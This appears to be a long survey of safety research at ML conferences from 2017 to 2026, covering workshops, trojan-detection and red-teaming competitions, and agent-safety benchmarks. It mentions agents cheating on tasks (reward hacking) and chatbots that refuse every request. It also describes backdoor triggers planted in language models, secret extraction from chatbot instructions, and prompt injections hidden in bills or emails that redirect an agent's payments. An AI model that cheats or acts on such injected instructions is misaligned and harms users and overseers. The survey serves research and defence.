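At each step *t* the agent is in a state *s*ₜ, takes an action *a*ₜ, and receives a reward *r* and a cost *c*. The discount factor *γ*, usually just under 1, makes later steps count for less, and *d* is the cost limit. A warehouse robot might receive a reward for every parcel it delivers and a cost of 1 for every collision. If *d* is 0.1 and *γ* is close enough to 1 to ignore, the robot is allowed an average of one collision every ten shifts.

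The designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, but would then have to decide how many parcels a collision is worth. If the penalty is too low, the robot keeps colliding with others. With a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm can find the right penalty by raising it whenever the robot exceeds that rate.

The limit applies only to an average. A robot that has one collision in every tenth shift meets it, and so does a robot that has a hundred collisions in one shift out of a thousand, because their averages are the same. The formula covers only the finished policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) and sets no limit on accidents during training, so researchers study safe exploration as a separate problem. The method also requires someone to define the cost function.

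The main workshop on such problems was *Safety and Robustness in Decision Making*, held at NeurIPS in Vancouver on 13 December 2019. NeurIPS lists Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, Shie Mannor, Yisong Yue, Marek Petrik and Yinlam Chow as its organizers, and names driving, power systems, health care and finance among the applications.

Two of the speakers discussed how to judge a new policy without trying it. A hospital can't let an untested program choose treatments, but it has records of what doctors did. Researchers can look for stretches of those records that match what the program would have done and see how the patients fared. A speaker from Cornell explained why this gets harder the longer treatment lasts. If the program's choice matches the doctors' nine times in ten at each decision, it will match throughout a course of 50 decisions only about 0.5 per cent of the time, so almost none of the records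 apply directly. He derived the smallest possible error for such estimates and showed that a better method avoids the difficulty for some kinds of problem. A speaker from Harvard preferred to have the computer find several different policies that can't be distinguished using the data, and let experts choose among them.

No talk abstract mentions long-term risk, but a few talks covered problems close to alignment. A speaker from the University of Texas discussed safe imitation, in which a robot learns from a person without being given that person's goals. A speaker from the Technion had a robot generate pictures of its plan for a person to check before it moved. About 80 people presented posters, including Victoria Krakovna, who had helped run the ICLR workshop seven months earlier.

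### Safe Machine Learning at ICLR 2019

*Safe Machine Learning: Specification, Robustness, and Assurance* took place in New Orleans on 6 May 2019, in the first year that ICLR hosted workshops on particular topics. About 100 people attended. The organizers said they wanted to bring together researchers working on near-term safety (the faults of existing systems) and long-term safety (problems that more advanced systems may cause or make worse). They expected many problems to span both. For instance, a system that exploits a badly specified objective would find cleverer ways to do so as it improved.

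They divided the subject into three categories, following Ortega and colleagues (2018):

- Specification is defining what the system is for. It covers reward hacking, side effects and fairness.
- Robustness is designing the system to withstand disturbances. It covers adaptation to new conditions, verification, worst-case performance and safe exploration.
- Assurance is monitoring, understanding and controlling the system before and during its operation. It covers interpretability, monitoring, privacy and interruptibility.

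The scheme grouped near-term and long-term topics together. Fairness in hiring shared a category with reward hacking because in both cases the system follows its data or reward and the result is still wrong. Interruptibility, one of Shane Legg's long-term problems from 2015, was listed alongside privacy.

Each category had one invited and one contributed talk. On specification, Dylan Hadfield-Menell spoke about expressing the alignment problem mathematically. On robustness, Ian Goodfellow asked researchers to look beyond small perturbations inside a norm ball and to develop dynamic defences, which keep changing so that an attacker can't prepare for a fixed target. On assurance, Cynthia Rudin argued that an interpretable model doesn't have to be less accurate. The reviewers also came from different fields, and included Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who worked on alignment; Nicholas Carlini,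 an expert on attacks; and Solon Barocas, who studies fairness (ICLR, 2019).

The papers were less balanced. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, sorted them as follows:

| Subject | Accepted papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | 5 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Other robustness | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
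| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |
| Total | 35 |

The workshop's emphasis on adversarial examples seems to reflect what researchers submitted rather than what the organizers wanted. Krakovna reports that half of the near-term submissions were on that subject, as were 14 of the 30 near-term papers accepted. If exactly half of the submissions were, an adversarial paper was about an eighth less likely to be accepted than another near-term paper, a difference of only a paper or two.

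The counts are much less informative about long-term work because Krakovna doesn't give the number of long-term submissions. The five acceptances could reflect few submissions or many rejections. Few submissions seems more likely, because many of the reviewers worked on alignment themselves. Long-term researchers often had to construct their own problem first, whereas an author with a new defence could test it on standard images with a standard *ε*. Other workshops must also have affected the mix of papers. Interpretability researchers could submit to *Debugging Machine Learning Models* at the same conference, ICLR 2019, and the following month ICML held *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* on the same day as the uncertainty workshop.

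The categories are also less firm than the numbers suggest. Two of the five long-term papers were about faulty objectives:

- David Krueger and colleagues studied agents that make their task easier by changing the world. A household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could wake the owner early, when the answer is easier to guess. They showed that a training method in which one learning process tunes another can give agents an incentive to do this, and how to remove it.
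- Ryan Carey altered three standard environments, including a pinball game, so that the reward the agent saw differed from the true one. He then tested a "quantilizer", which picks at random from the best-looking fraction of a set of plausible actions instead of always taking the very best, and so is less likely to pick one that only looks good because of an error in the reward. It earned more true reward than either an ordinary agent or one that only imitated.

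Two more papers were about avoiding disasters. Vanessa Kosoy designed an agent that hands some decisions to an adviser to avoid traps it could never recover from. Zac Kenton and colleagues trained agents in a few simple grid worlds and measured how often they had catastrophes in new ones. Combining several trained models helped, as did adding a classifier that blocked dangerous actions. Both papers would have fitted under safe reinforcement learning, which would leave three long-term papers. The last of these, by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, contained no machine learning and proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI developers to buy their services.

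Speakers on the panels looked for common ground and agreed that better interpretability would help with every safety problem. Reward hacking also resembles an adversarial attack, as Goodfellow had argued in 2017. But panelists also warned that although near-term and long-term problems are often similar, a method that fixes a near-term problem may not be general enough for alignment.

The warning applies to all three technical programmes. A defence that works inside a norm ball assumes the attacker makes only small changes, but an agent seeking reward is not limited to small changes, as the boat in *CoastRunners* showed. Researchers usually measure calibration on data similar to the training data, while the long-term worry is about situations unlike any before. A cost constraint works only if someone can define the cost, which is easier for collisions than for manipulation.

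Still, some methods did transfer on a small scale. Kenton and colleagues combined several models, a standard way of estimating uncertainty, to prevent catastrophes in grid worlds. Some researchers also moved between the fields. The *Accepted papers* page includes work on adversarial training by Marc Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, and a study by Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, Carlini and colleagues of a side effect of norm-ball defences. A model that learns to ignore every small change to its input may also ignore one that alters the right answer.

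The second panel recommended more realistic threat models, more help from social scientists in defining fairness, better cybersecurity, and richer environments for testing alignment. One idea was to have an agent build something new in *Minecraft* without touching what was already there.

### Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems

Two years later, on 7 May 2021, ICLR hosted an online workshop with a similar ambition, *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*. Xinyun Chen, Dawn Song and five co-organizers wrote that security researchers study worst-case attacks, while safety researchers study constraints a system must respect, such as a car not hitting pedestrians. They called the workshop "the first attempts towards bridging the gap" between the two. This was an overstatement, since the New Orleans organizers had already listed security among the fields they wanted to unite.

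The final topic in ICLR's *Call for Papers* (2021) was "Futuristic concerns about AI safety", but few of the accepted papers addressed it. Only two of the 50 titles on the *Accepted Papers* page contain the word "safe", and both papers are on reinforcement learning. *Moral Scenarios for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, was probably the closest to alignment. Most of the others were about attacks and defences.

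Many of these attacks were more realistic than the usual ones of 2019, as the New Orleans panel had wanted. Some papers dealt with poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Others dealt with printed patches that an attacker could stick on an object. Dequan Wang and colleagues presented a dynamic defence of the general kind Goodfellow had called for. But many authors still worked with norm balls. RobustBench, a standard benchmark by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues for comparing defences against norm-ball attacks, received an honourable mention.

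The prize money came from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, which recommended a $3,000 grant under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, according to Good Ventures' *International Conference on Learning Representations*. The grant covered a best-paper award of $1,000, the $500 honourable mention and free registration for authors. ICLR (2021) names 25 of these authors. The best-paper award went to Ditto, a method for training models across many separate devices so that the models are fairer to each user and harder to corrupt.

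## Safety competitions, 2017–2026

Anyone who invents a defence against adversarial examples also chooses the attacks to test it with, and has little reason to search hard for one that breaks it. In a competition, rival teams do the searching. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) that a contest between independent teams resembles a real attack much more closely than an inventor's own test, although it is less conclusive than a mathematical proof.

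NeurIPS has had a competition track since 2017. Organizers release some data for practice but keep the final test data secret. They score entries with a formula announced in advance and rank them on a leaderboard. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022, teams could submit five sets of answers a day during a three-month practice phase, according to the host site's listing, CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022). A team that used every attempt could check about 450 sets of guesses and gradually fit its method to the practice answers, so these scores didn't count towards the final ranking. The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) prize rules required winners to share their code, and the organizers invited the first-placed teams to speak at NeurIPS and co-author the report. *Trojan Detection Challenge Datasets* (2022) records that the organizers had to replace the first version of the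 data because of a loophole in the practice set.

### Attacks and defences at NIPS 2017

Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, ran a contest on adversarial examples in the competition track's first year. Entrants submitted three kinds of program. Untargeted attacks altered photographs to make unknown image classifiers mislabel them in any way, targeted attacks tried to produce one particular wrong label, and defences were classifiers that had to label altered photographs correctly. The organizers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret images, and limited the size of each alteration to a maximum they picked at random. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

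A defence *d* earned a point whenever it labelled an attacked image correctly, and its score was the fraction of points it won:

score(*d*) = (1 / |*A*|*N*) Σₐ Σₖ [ *d*(*a*(*I*ₖ)) = *y*ₖ ]

Here |*A*| is the number of attacks *a*, *N* is the number of images, and *y*ₖ is the right label for image *I*ₖ. The square bracket equals 1 if the defence gives that label and 0 if it doesn't.

A team from Tsinghua University won the defence track and both attack tracks. The published scores imply that 145 attacks counted, each worth up to 5,000 points, so the team's defence earned 691,044 of a possible 725,000 points, or 95.3 per cent. But when facing the attack that worked best against it, the defence labelled only 11.8 per cent of images correctly. Excluding that attack would have raised its score only to 95.9 per cent, even though a real attacker who discovered the attack would use it every time.

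Kurakin and colleagues calculated these worst cases after the contest. The defence ranked 24th had the best one, at 53.6 per cent, so it would have won if defences had been ranked by their worst case. The average also made every defence look stronger than it was, because many of the attacks were weak. The best targeted attack succeeded only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the best untargeted one.

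The contest rules also helped the winners because attackers could not examine or query the defences. The winners used a neural network to clean each image before classifying it, and trained that network on the output of 14 kinds of attack, according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). Kurakin and colleagues warn that such defences have failed when the attacker knows about them, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the defences would fare against someone who could examine or query them.

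The contest attracted people from outside the field. Kurakin and colleagues thought robustness to adversarial examples was part of AI safety, since attackers might one day exploit similar weaknesses to take control of very capable systems, but entrants didn't need to have a view on this. Members of the leading teams who co-authored the report worked at Sony Mobile, Snap, the music-app company Smule and Yale's physics department, and one was an independent scholar. Kurakin also joined the team behind a follow-up, the *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018).

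### The Trojan Detection Challenge, 2022

In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) investigated how hard it is to find a trojan, or backdoor, designed to stay hidden. Hendrycks and another organizer, Dawn Song, had already run workshops on robustness and security. Open Philanthropy paid for the $50,000 prize pool, and the ML Safety Newsletter advertised the challenge to safety researchers.

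In the detection track, teams received image classifiers and scored each one on how likely it was to contain a trojan. The organizers judged these scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent, and a perfect detector gets 100. Altogether, 193 teams joined and 70 submitted entries.

| Task | Measure | Best baseline | Winner |
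|---|---|---|---|
| Detect trojaned networks | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Name the wrong label the trojan produces | accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger in the image | overlap with its true area | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Plant a trojan that evades detectors | highest detector AUROC (lower is better) | 73.9% | 49.3% |
| Final round: detect trojans made by an evasion entrant | AUROC | 60.3% | 100% |

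A team from Exness, an online broker, won the detection track. The team calculated simple statistics about the weights in each layer of a network and fed them to a simple model. Mazeika and colleagues were surprised that this worked, given how many weights a network has. They took it as good news for defenders, because it suggests that an attacker can't easily plant a trojan without leaving traces. They also learned from the final round that a trojan that evades every existing detector may still be easy for a new one to find.

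But the entrants trained their detectors on 1,000 labelled networks, half of them trojaned, from the same source as the test networks. A company checking one downloaded model wouldn't have hundreds of earlier examples of the attacker's work. The winning detectors may have learned to recognize the organizers' way of planting trojans rather than trojans in general. Most winning teams also used different methods for different types of network, which works well when the types are known in advance. The contest was partly unrealistic by design, because the organizers limited the evasion task to small networks so that nobody would develop a well-hidden trojan for a state-of-the-art model.

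The evasion task also had a scoring flaw, which invited a mild form of reward hacking. Entrants could improve their scores by pushing the AUROC of two fixed detectors below 50 per cent. But a detector that is reliably wrong is still useful, because a defender can reverse its scores and turn an AUROC of 20 per cent into 80. Mazeika and colleagues, who designed the formula, found that the winners still beat the baseline trojans after allowing for this.

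### Triggers in language models, 2023

Locating the trigger had been the only task on which even the winners did badly, and the next edition made a version of it central. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) describes two tracks, one on trojans and one on red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults). Both used language models, with separate divisions for smaller and larger models. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) advertises a $30,000 reward and lists 188 registered participants in the trojan division for smaller models and 121 in the one for larger models.

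The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in each trojan-track model. Each trigger was a phrase that made the model produce a particular harmful string, such as a damaging computer command. Some of the phrases looked innocuous. There were 100 strings with ten triggers each. Teams received all the strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the other 800 triggers.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, explain that the score was the average of two numbers between 0 and 1. Recall measured how closely a team's triggers resembled the planted ones. The other number, REASR, measured how reliably the team's triggers made the model produce the harmful strings. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives figures for one good run, with a recall of 0.167 and a REASR of 0.987:

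(0.167 + 0.987) / 2 = 0.577

The run earned more than half the marks, although it did hardly better than chance at finding the triggers the organizers had planted. Random sentences similar to the known triggers got a recall of about 0.14 because some of their words overlapped with those in the planted triggers.

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, report that no team's recall of the planted triggers exceeded 17 per cent. That included their own team, which won the smaller trojan division. The teams had found other inputs that happened to produce the same strings as the planted triggers. A language model seems to have many such accidental triggers, and nobody had a reliable way to tell them from the planted ones.

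Straznickas and colleagues point out that a real defender would not know the harmful outputs, would have no sample triggers and might not have the original model to compare. The entrants had all three and still failed, so the artificial setting makes the result more convincing. Success in 2022 under similarly favorable conditions showed much less. The organizers had trained the models to resist standard search methods, and Straznickas and colleagues think it is probably much easier to detect tampering than to recover the exact trigger. The 2023 contest did not test whether entrants could detect tampering, so their failure doesn't mean that trojans in language models are undetectable.

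In the red-teaming track, entrants built automatic methods for getting a safety-trained model to misbehave in specified ways. A program can misjudge whether a long answer is harmful, and the organizers did not rely on one to decide the prizes. Mazeika (2023) told entrants in *TDC 2023 Update* that manual evaluation had decided the final order of the top ten teams.

### Chatbots and agents, 2024–2026

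NeurIPS hosted a successor the next year. *CLAS 2024* (Xiang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first competition to cover the safety of both language models and agents built on them. In two of its three tracks, teams again had to recover planted triggers. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) now includes one of these tasks in a test of whether AI agents can solve machine learning research problems. The task kept the same two measures, recall and REASR, despite what had happened in 2023. NeurIPS (2024) also listed contests on privacy in language models and on cooperation between agents.

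A contest at SaTML, a smaller conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, returned to the 2017 format of attack against defence. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams hid a secret code in a chatbot's instructions and then tried to extract one another's. The organizers judged defences by how few teams broke them, and attackers by how many secrets they extracted and how few attempts they needed. They first checked that each defended model was still useful, so that teams could not win with a chatbot that refused every request, and 44 of the 72 defences passed.

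All 44 defences leaked their secret at least once. The winning attackers broke 42, all but their own, according to SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF's *Thanks to everyone and congrats to the winners!* (2024). Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that researchers should test a defence against attackers who adapt to it and can hold a conversation. Chats with four or more messages from the attacker made up 15 per cent of successful attacks but 6 per cent of failed ones.

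Some entrants clearly tailored their defences to the competition. Two of the three prizewinning defences changed the capitalization of the chatbot's answers, which helps protect a short case-sensitive code but would do almost nothing to protect a customer's address. These defences mostly don't carry over to real chatbots, though the general lesson about adaptive attackers probably does.

The largest contest of the period, held outside any conference, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The security company Gray Swan AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute invited the public to attack 22 language models acting as agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, for prizes totalling $171,800. The contest had 44 scenarios with simulated tools, including one in which a medical assistant must not reveal another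 patient's records. AI judges assessed each attempt, and the organizers referred difficult appeals to human experts at government institutes.

More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants made every model break its rules. Attacks worked in 27.1 per cent of sessions when placed in material the agent was reading, such as a web page or an email, but in only 5.7 per cent when the attacker addressed the agent directly. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer. Because many of these models were in commercial use, the results reflect real deployments more closely than those of earlier contests, at least for the models of early 2025.

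The scoring still shaped what participants did. Gray Swan ranked them by the number of different breaks and then by speed. The top five all had 924 breaks, so speed determined their order. This rule rewards participants who find one widely useful attack and reuse it quickly, and gives no extra credit for more dangerous breaks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that many attacks worked across models and tasks with little change. This is a worrying sign of shared weaknesses, but the ranking also gave participants a reason to look for such attacks.

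### What attracts entrants

Large prizes don't guarantee many teams. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, count 18 teams in the detection track of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge and at most 26 in the trojan track of 2023. Their own 2025 contest, run with the European Space Agency, offered $1,000 in total prizes and drew 217 teams. Teams had to reconstruct triggers hidden in models that forecast spacecraft readings, which is no easier a subject for newcomers.

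The website may partly explain the difference. Kotowski and colleagues, like the organizers of the 2017 contest, used Kaggle, where many data scientists already compete for practice and reputation. They also provided a working baseline and a data file of only 28 megabytes. A convenient task on a popular site may attract more people who have never read a safety paper than a bigger prize would.

Conference organizers now look for the scoring problems that affected the earlier contests. Reviewers of competition proposals for NeurIPS 2026 had to consider whether each proposal had safeguards against "overfitting, gaming, reward hacking, and evaluator manipulation". None of the 16 competitions that NeurIPS accepted has "safety" in its title, but three cover related subjects: interpretability, model steerability and predicting the results of AI evaluations. The competition sessions are planned for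 11 and 12 December.

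## Tracks for benchmarks and position papers, 2021–2026

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can use to compare systems. Until 2021, researchers had little reason to submit benchmarks to NeurIPS. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, Vanschoren and Yeung counted fewer than five accepted papers a year that proposed new datasets, and only about ten that compared algorithms systematically across many datasets.

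They blamed this partly on incentives. An author could get a paper accepted by beating the record on a few popular datasets, so there was little to gain from building a better dataset. The review rules also suited datasets poorly. Main-track papers are anonymous, but authors often can't move a dataset to an anonymous site. Reviewers of a dataset also need to check how its makers collected it, whether it is biased and whether it will stay available.

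The new Datasets and Benchmarks track therefore let reviewers see authors' names and required full documentation of the data. In its first year it accepted 174 of 484 submissions, or 36 per cent (Vanschoren and Yeung, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*). Submissions rose to 987 in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, about four times the first-year total. The main track grew more slowly, from 9,467 submissions in 2020 to a little over twice that in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025).

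### Stricter review and a new name

As the track grew, its chairs brought it closer to the main track. By 2024 it accepted 25.3 per cent of submissions, compared with 25.8 per cent in the main track. Its papers remained harder to score, as the chairs explain in NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). A dataset is seldom technically wrong in the way a proof can be, so reviewers' scores tend to be high and close together. The chairs asked senior area chairs to rank the papers in their batch and to justify in writing any that fell below the track's average score of 4.25.

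In a NeurIPS survey about the 2025 edition, 11 per cent of the 155 reviewers who responded said they had judged datasets from the paper alone, without looking at the data. This is a particular weakness for safety benchmarks, because a reviewer may need to read the test questions to see whether a request labelled "harmful" is really harmful.

NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations & Datasets for 2026 and widened its scope to include auditing, red teaming and criticism of existing benchmarks. Reviewers no longer see authors' names unless anonymity is impractical. Authors must explain what claims their evaluation can support, and on what assumptions. Those who submit datasets must describe matters such as biases and sensitive content in a machine-readable file. Few did so in 2025, when it was optional. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues warned in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations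 and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that reviewers would see a flag on any dataset without this information.

These rules suit safety research well. Safety researchers often want to show that a system fails, and may have no better system to offer. In this track a submission "need not 'beat a baseline'", and negative results are welcome. Researchers on long-term safety often have to construct their own problem first. They can publish that problem here, and others can then work on it even if they don't care about it for the same reasons.

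RobustBench, presented at ICLR's 2021 security workshop, appeared in the track later that year. But safety was a small part of the early programme, and Vanschoren and Yeung's breakdown of the first 174 papers has no category for it. The track's two prizes in 2022 went to a collection of 5.85 billion captioned images and a set of *Minecraft* tasks for training more capable agents (Agarwal, Oh and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards*). A safety benchmark won one of the two prizes in 2023.

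### Three safety benchmarks

The 2023 winner was *DecodingTrust*, in which Wang, Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight subjects, including toxic language, privacy, fairness and robustness. In the stereotype test, they asked a model whether it agreed with a prejudiced statement and measured the share of replies that agreed, so a lower score was better. They repeated the test with different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. GPT-4 was generally more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests, but easier to mislead with hostile instructions. Wang and colleagues suggested this was because GPT-4 followed instructions more precisely, including bad ones.

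*AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, tests agents that use tools such as email and online banking, with 97 tasks and 629 security tests. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a bill in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to send money elsewhere, an attack called prompt injection. After the run, a program checks the simulated bank account to see whether the agent paid the bill, the attacker or both. Because no language model judges the result, an agent can't raise its score by persuading the judge.

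The agents tested in *AgentDojo* in 2024 completed fewer than 66 per cent of the tasks even when nobody attacked them. Attacks on the best agents succeeded less than 25 per cent of the time, and a separate detector cut this to 8 per cent. More capable agents tended to be easier to attack, partly because a weak agent may try to follow the attacker's instruction and fail. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect incompetence, so *AgentDojo* also reports how often agents complete the user's task.

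*OS-Harm* (2025), by Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, extended this approach to agents that operate a whole computer. Its 150 tasks cover harmful user requests, prompt injections, and damage caused by the agent's own mistakes. Harm on a computer takes too many forms to detect with a simple check of the final state, so a language model judges a record of each run. The model's verdicts on safety matched those of human annotators fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.79. (F1 combines the share of unsafe runs that a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) The leading models of early 2025 complied with many of the harmful requests, were fairly vulnerable to prompt injections, and occasionally did something unsafe unprompted.

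Models have changed a great deal since these papers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for the newest models on the company's own tests, which cover some of the same dangers. Two of the tests measure how often a single attack gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. A third measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
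|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These rates are low, but the tasks and attacks differ from those in the NeurIPS benchmarks, so comparing them with the older figures doesn't measure progress. Attackers who can try many times still succeed. In Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026, 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts on 26 models worked.

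### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A model might score better on a safety benchmark only because it is more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (2024), which appeared in the same NeurIPS track, tests for this. It reduces each model's results on ordinary capability tests to one number, using the weighted combination that best accounts for the differences between models, and measures how closely each safety benchmark's scores follow that number. Many followed it closely. A company could then train a more capable model in the usual way and present the higher score as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

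Two ways of scoring a model's confidence illustrate the problem. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *c*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Take two perfectly calibrated models:

| Model | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 |
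| Stronger | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 |

The stronger model has a much better Brier score, although both models are equally well calibrated. Consistent with this, *Safetywashing* found that Brier scores correlate strongly with capability, while calibration error correlates with it much less.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), several of whose researchers worked on *Safetywashing*, applies the same idea in its *Research Projects*, where it declines to pursue research that makes models safer only by making them more capable. This makes sense for a small organization, since companies will pay for capability anyway, but it is less convincing as a reason to dismiss a benchmark. A hospital choosing between two models will want to know whether the stronger one makes fewer dangerous mistakes. A correlation across models may also arise because companies give their newest models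 both more general training and more safety training. And a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, as *Safetywashing* acknowledges, because a badly designed test can be unrelated to everything.

Some safety tests clearly measure something other than general capability. *DecodingTrust* and *AgentDojo* both found ways in which more capable models did worse. In Gray Swan's results, Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, although both were among the leading models in the same month. General capability alone probably can't explain such a large difference.

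Like the SaTML contest, a test of harmful requests has to guard against models that refuse everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless ones it answers, and gives refusals more weight. The index leaves out bias, manipulation and other subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement, so a model can get the top score and still behave badly on those subjects.

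Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Once the questions are public, they may end up in the next model's training data, and that model can then score well without being any safer. Sometimes models also outperform the people who grade them. At a July 2026 meeting in Seoul held by FAR.AI, a safety research organization, speakers discussed benchmarks on which models had already overtaken the expert graders, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

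Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason and takes new attacks from its public contests. But outsiders then can't check whether the questions are good, and the same company writes and runs the test. The 2026 NeurIPS call instead requires the data for accepted papers to be public before the final version is due. That helps reviewers and later researchers, but it probably shortens the useful life of a safety benchmark. The new scope partly makes up for this, because researchers can now publish a study showing that a benchmark is no longer useful and get the same credit as for building one.

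### Position papers

ICML opened a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. These papers can include arguments about safety that a benchmark can't settle. Authors may use evidence from any discipline or pure reasoning. NeurIPS requires the title to state the position, and it rejects literature reviews and papers that belong in another track.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, was one of the first ICML position papers. Companies forbid misuse of their models, and a researcher who tests whether a model will help with a crime can look like a criminal. Some researchers doing the kind of work described above therefore feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise to protect the accounts of people doing research in good faith and not to sue them. Because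 criminals could claim to be researchers, one option in the paper is to let independent bodies, such as universities, decide who qualifies. This would also stop companies from admitting only friendly critics.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues made a more theoretical argument at the same conference, in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). Developers commonly train language models on people's judgements of which answer is better, but people disagree. Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C as follows:

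- first person: A, B, C
- second person: B, C, A
- third person: C, A, B

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores for the answers can agree with all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A developer who trains a model to predict one score per answer still favours somebody's view, perhaps without noticing. Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, to choose whom to ask and how to combine their replies. The theory is best known for proofs that no method has every desirable property, so developers can't use it to determine which method is fair, but they can use it to see what they give up by choosing one.

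The first NeurIPS position paper track, in 2025, was much more selective than the conference's other tracks. Engelhardt and Gorman's *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* reports 657 submissions. The chairs rejected 140 without review, many of them from authors who wanted the whole field to adopt their own technical method. Of the 496 papers that went forward, NeurIPS accepted 40, or 8 per cent, in the hope of giving each one more attention. Authors complained that accepting so few papers limited the range of views, and that they couldn't reply to their reviewers.

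The decisions were also late, and some authors missed the chance to submit elsewhere. About 35 per cent of reviewers had been unresponsive. For 2026, NeurIPS introduced a discussion between authors and reviewers, took reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks, and put more weight on the quality of a paper's argument than on how much debate it might start.

### AI-written position papers

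The 2026 chairs allowed authors to use AI in their research but required people to do most of the writing. They argued that AI-generated text can depart from what its authors meant, and that reviewers then bear the cost of checking it. To enforce the rule they used Pangram, a commercial detector, which splits a paper into passages and reports the percentage that seem to contain AI-generated text. NeurIPS published results for both tracks:

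| Track | Papers scoring 90% or more, 2025 | Papers scoring 90% or more, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position papers | 11.9% | 42.7% |
| Datasets & Benchmarks, now Evaluations & Datasets | 0.8% | 9.3% |

These passages were 250 to 350 words long, so a few AI-written sentences might have counted against a whole page. The chairs repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words, and the share of position papers scoring 90 per cent or more fell to 12.7 per cent. They also tested different uses of AI on ten passages published before ChatGPT. The detector flagged no passages where AI was used in ways the rule permitted, such as proofreading, but it flagged passages that AI had written from a one-sentence plan.

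The chairs then rejected 178 papers, 18.4 per cent of the total, without a normal right of appeal:

- 77 scored at least 90 per cent.
- 79 scored at least 80 per cent, and there was other evidence, such as another rejected paper by one of the authors.
- 22 scored at least 50 per cent, and their authors had denied using AI or had not declared it.

For another 123 papers, which scored between 80 and 90 per cent, they asked the authors to prove by 15 June that people had done the real work.

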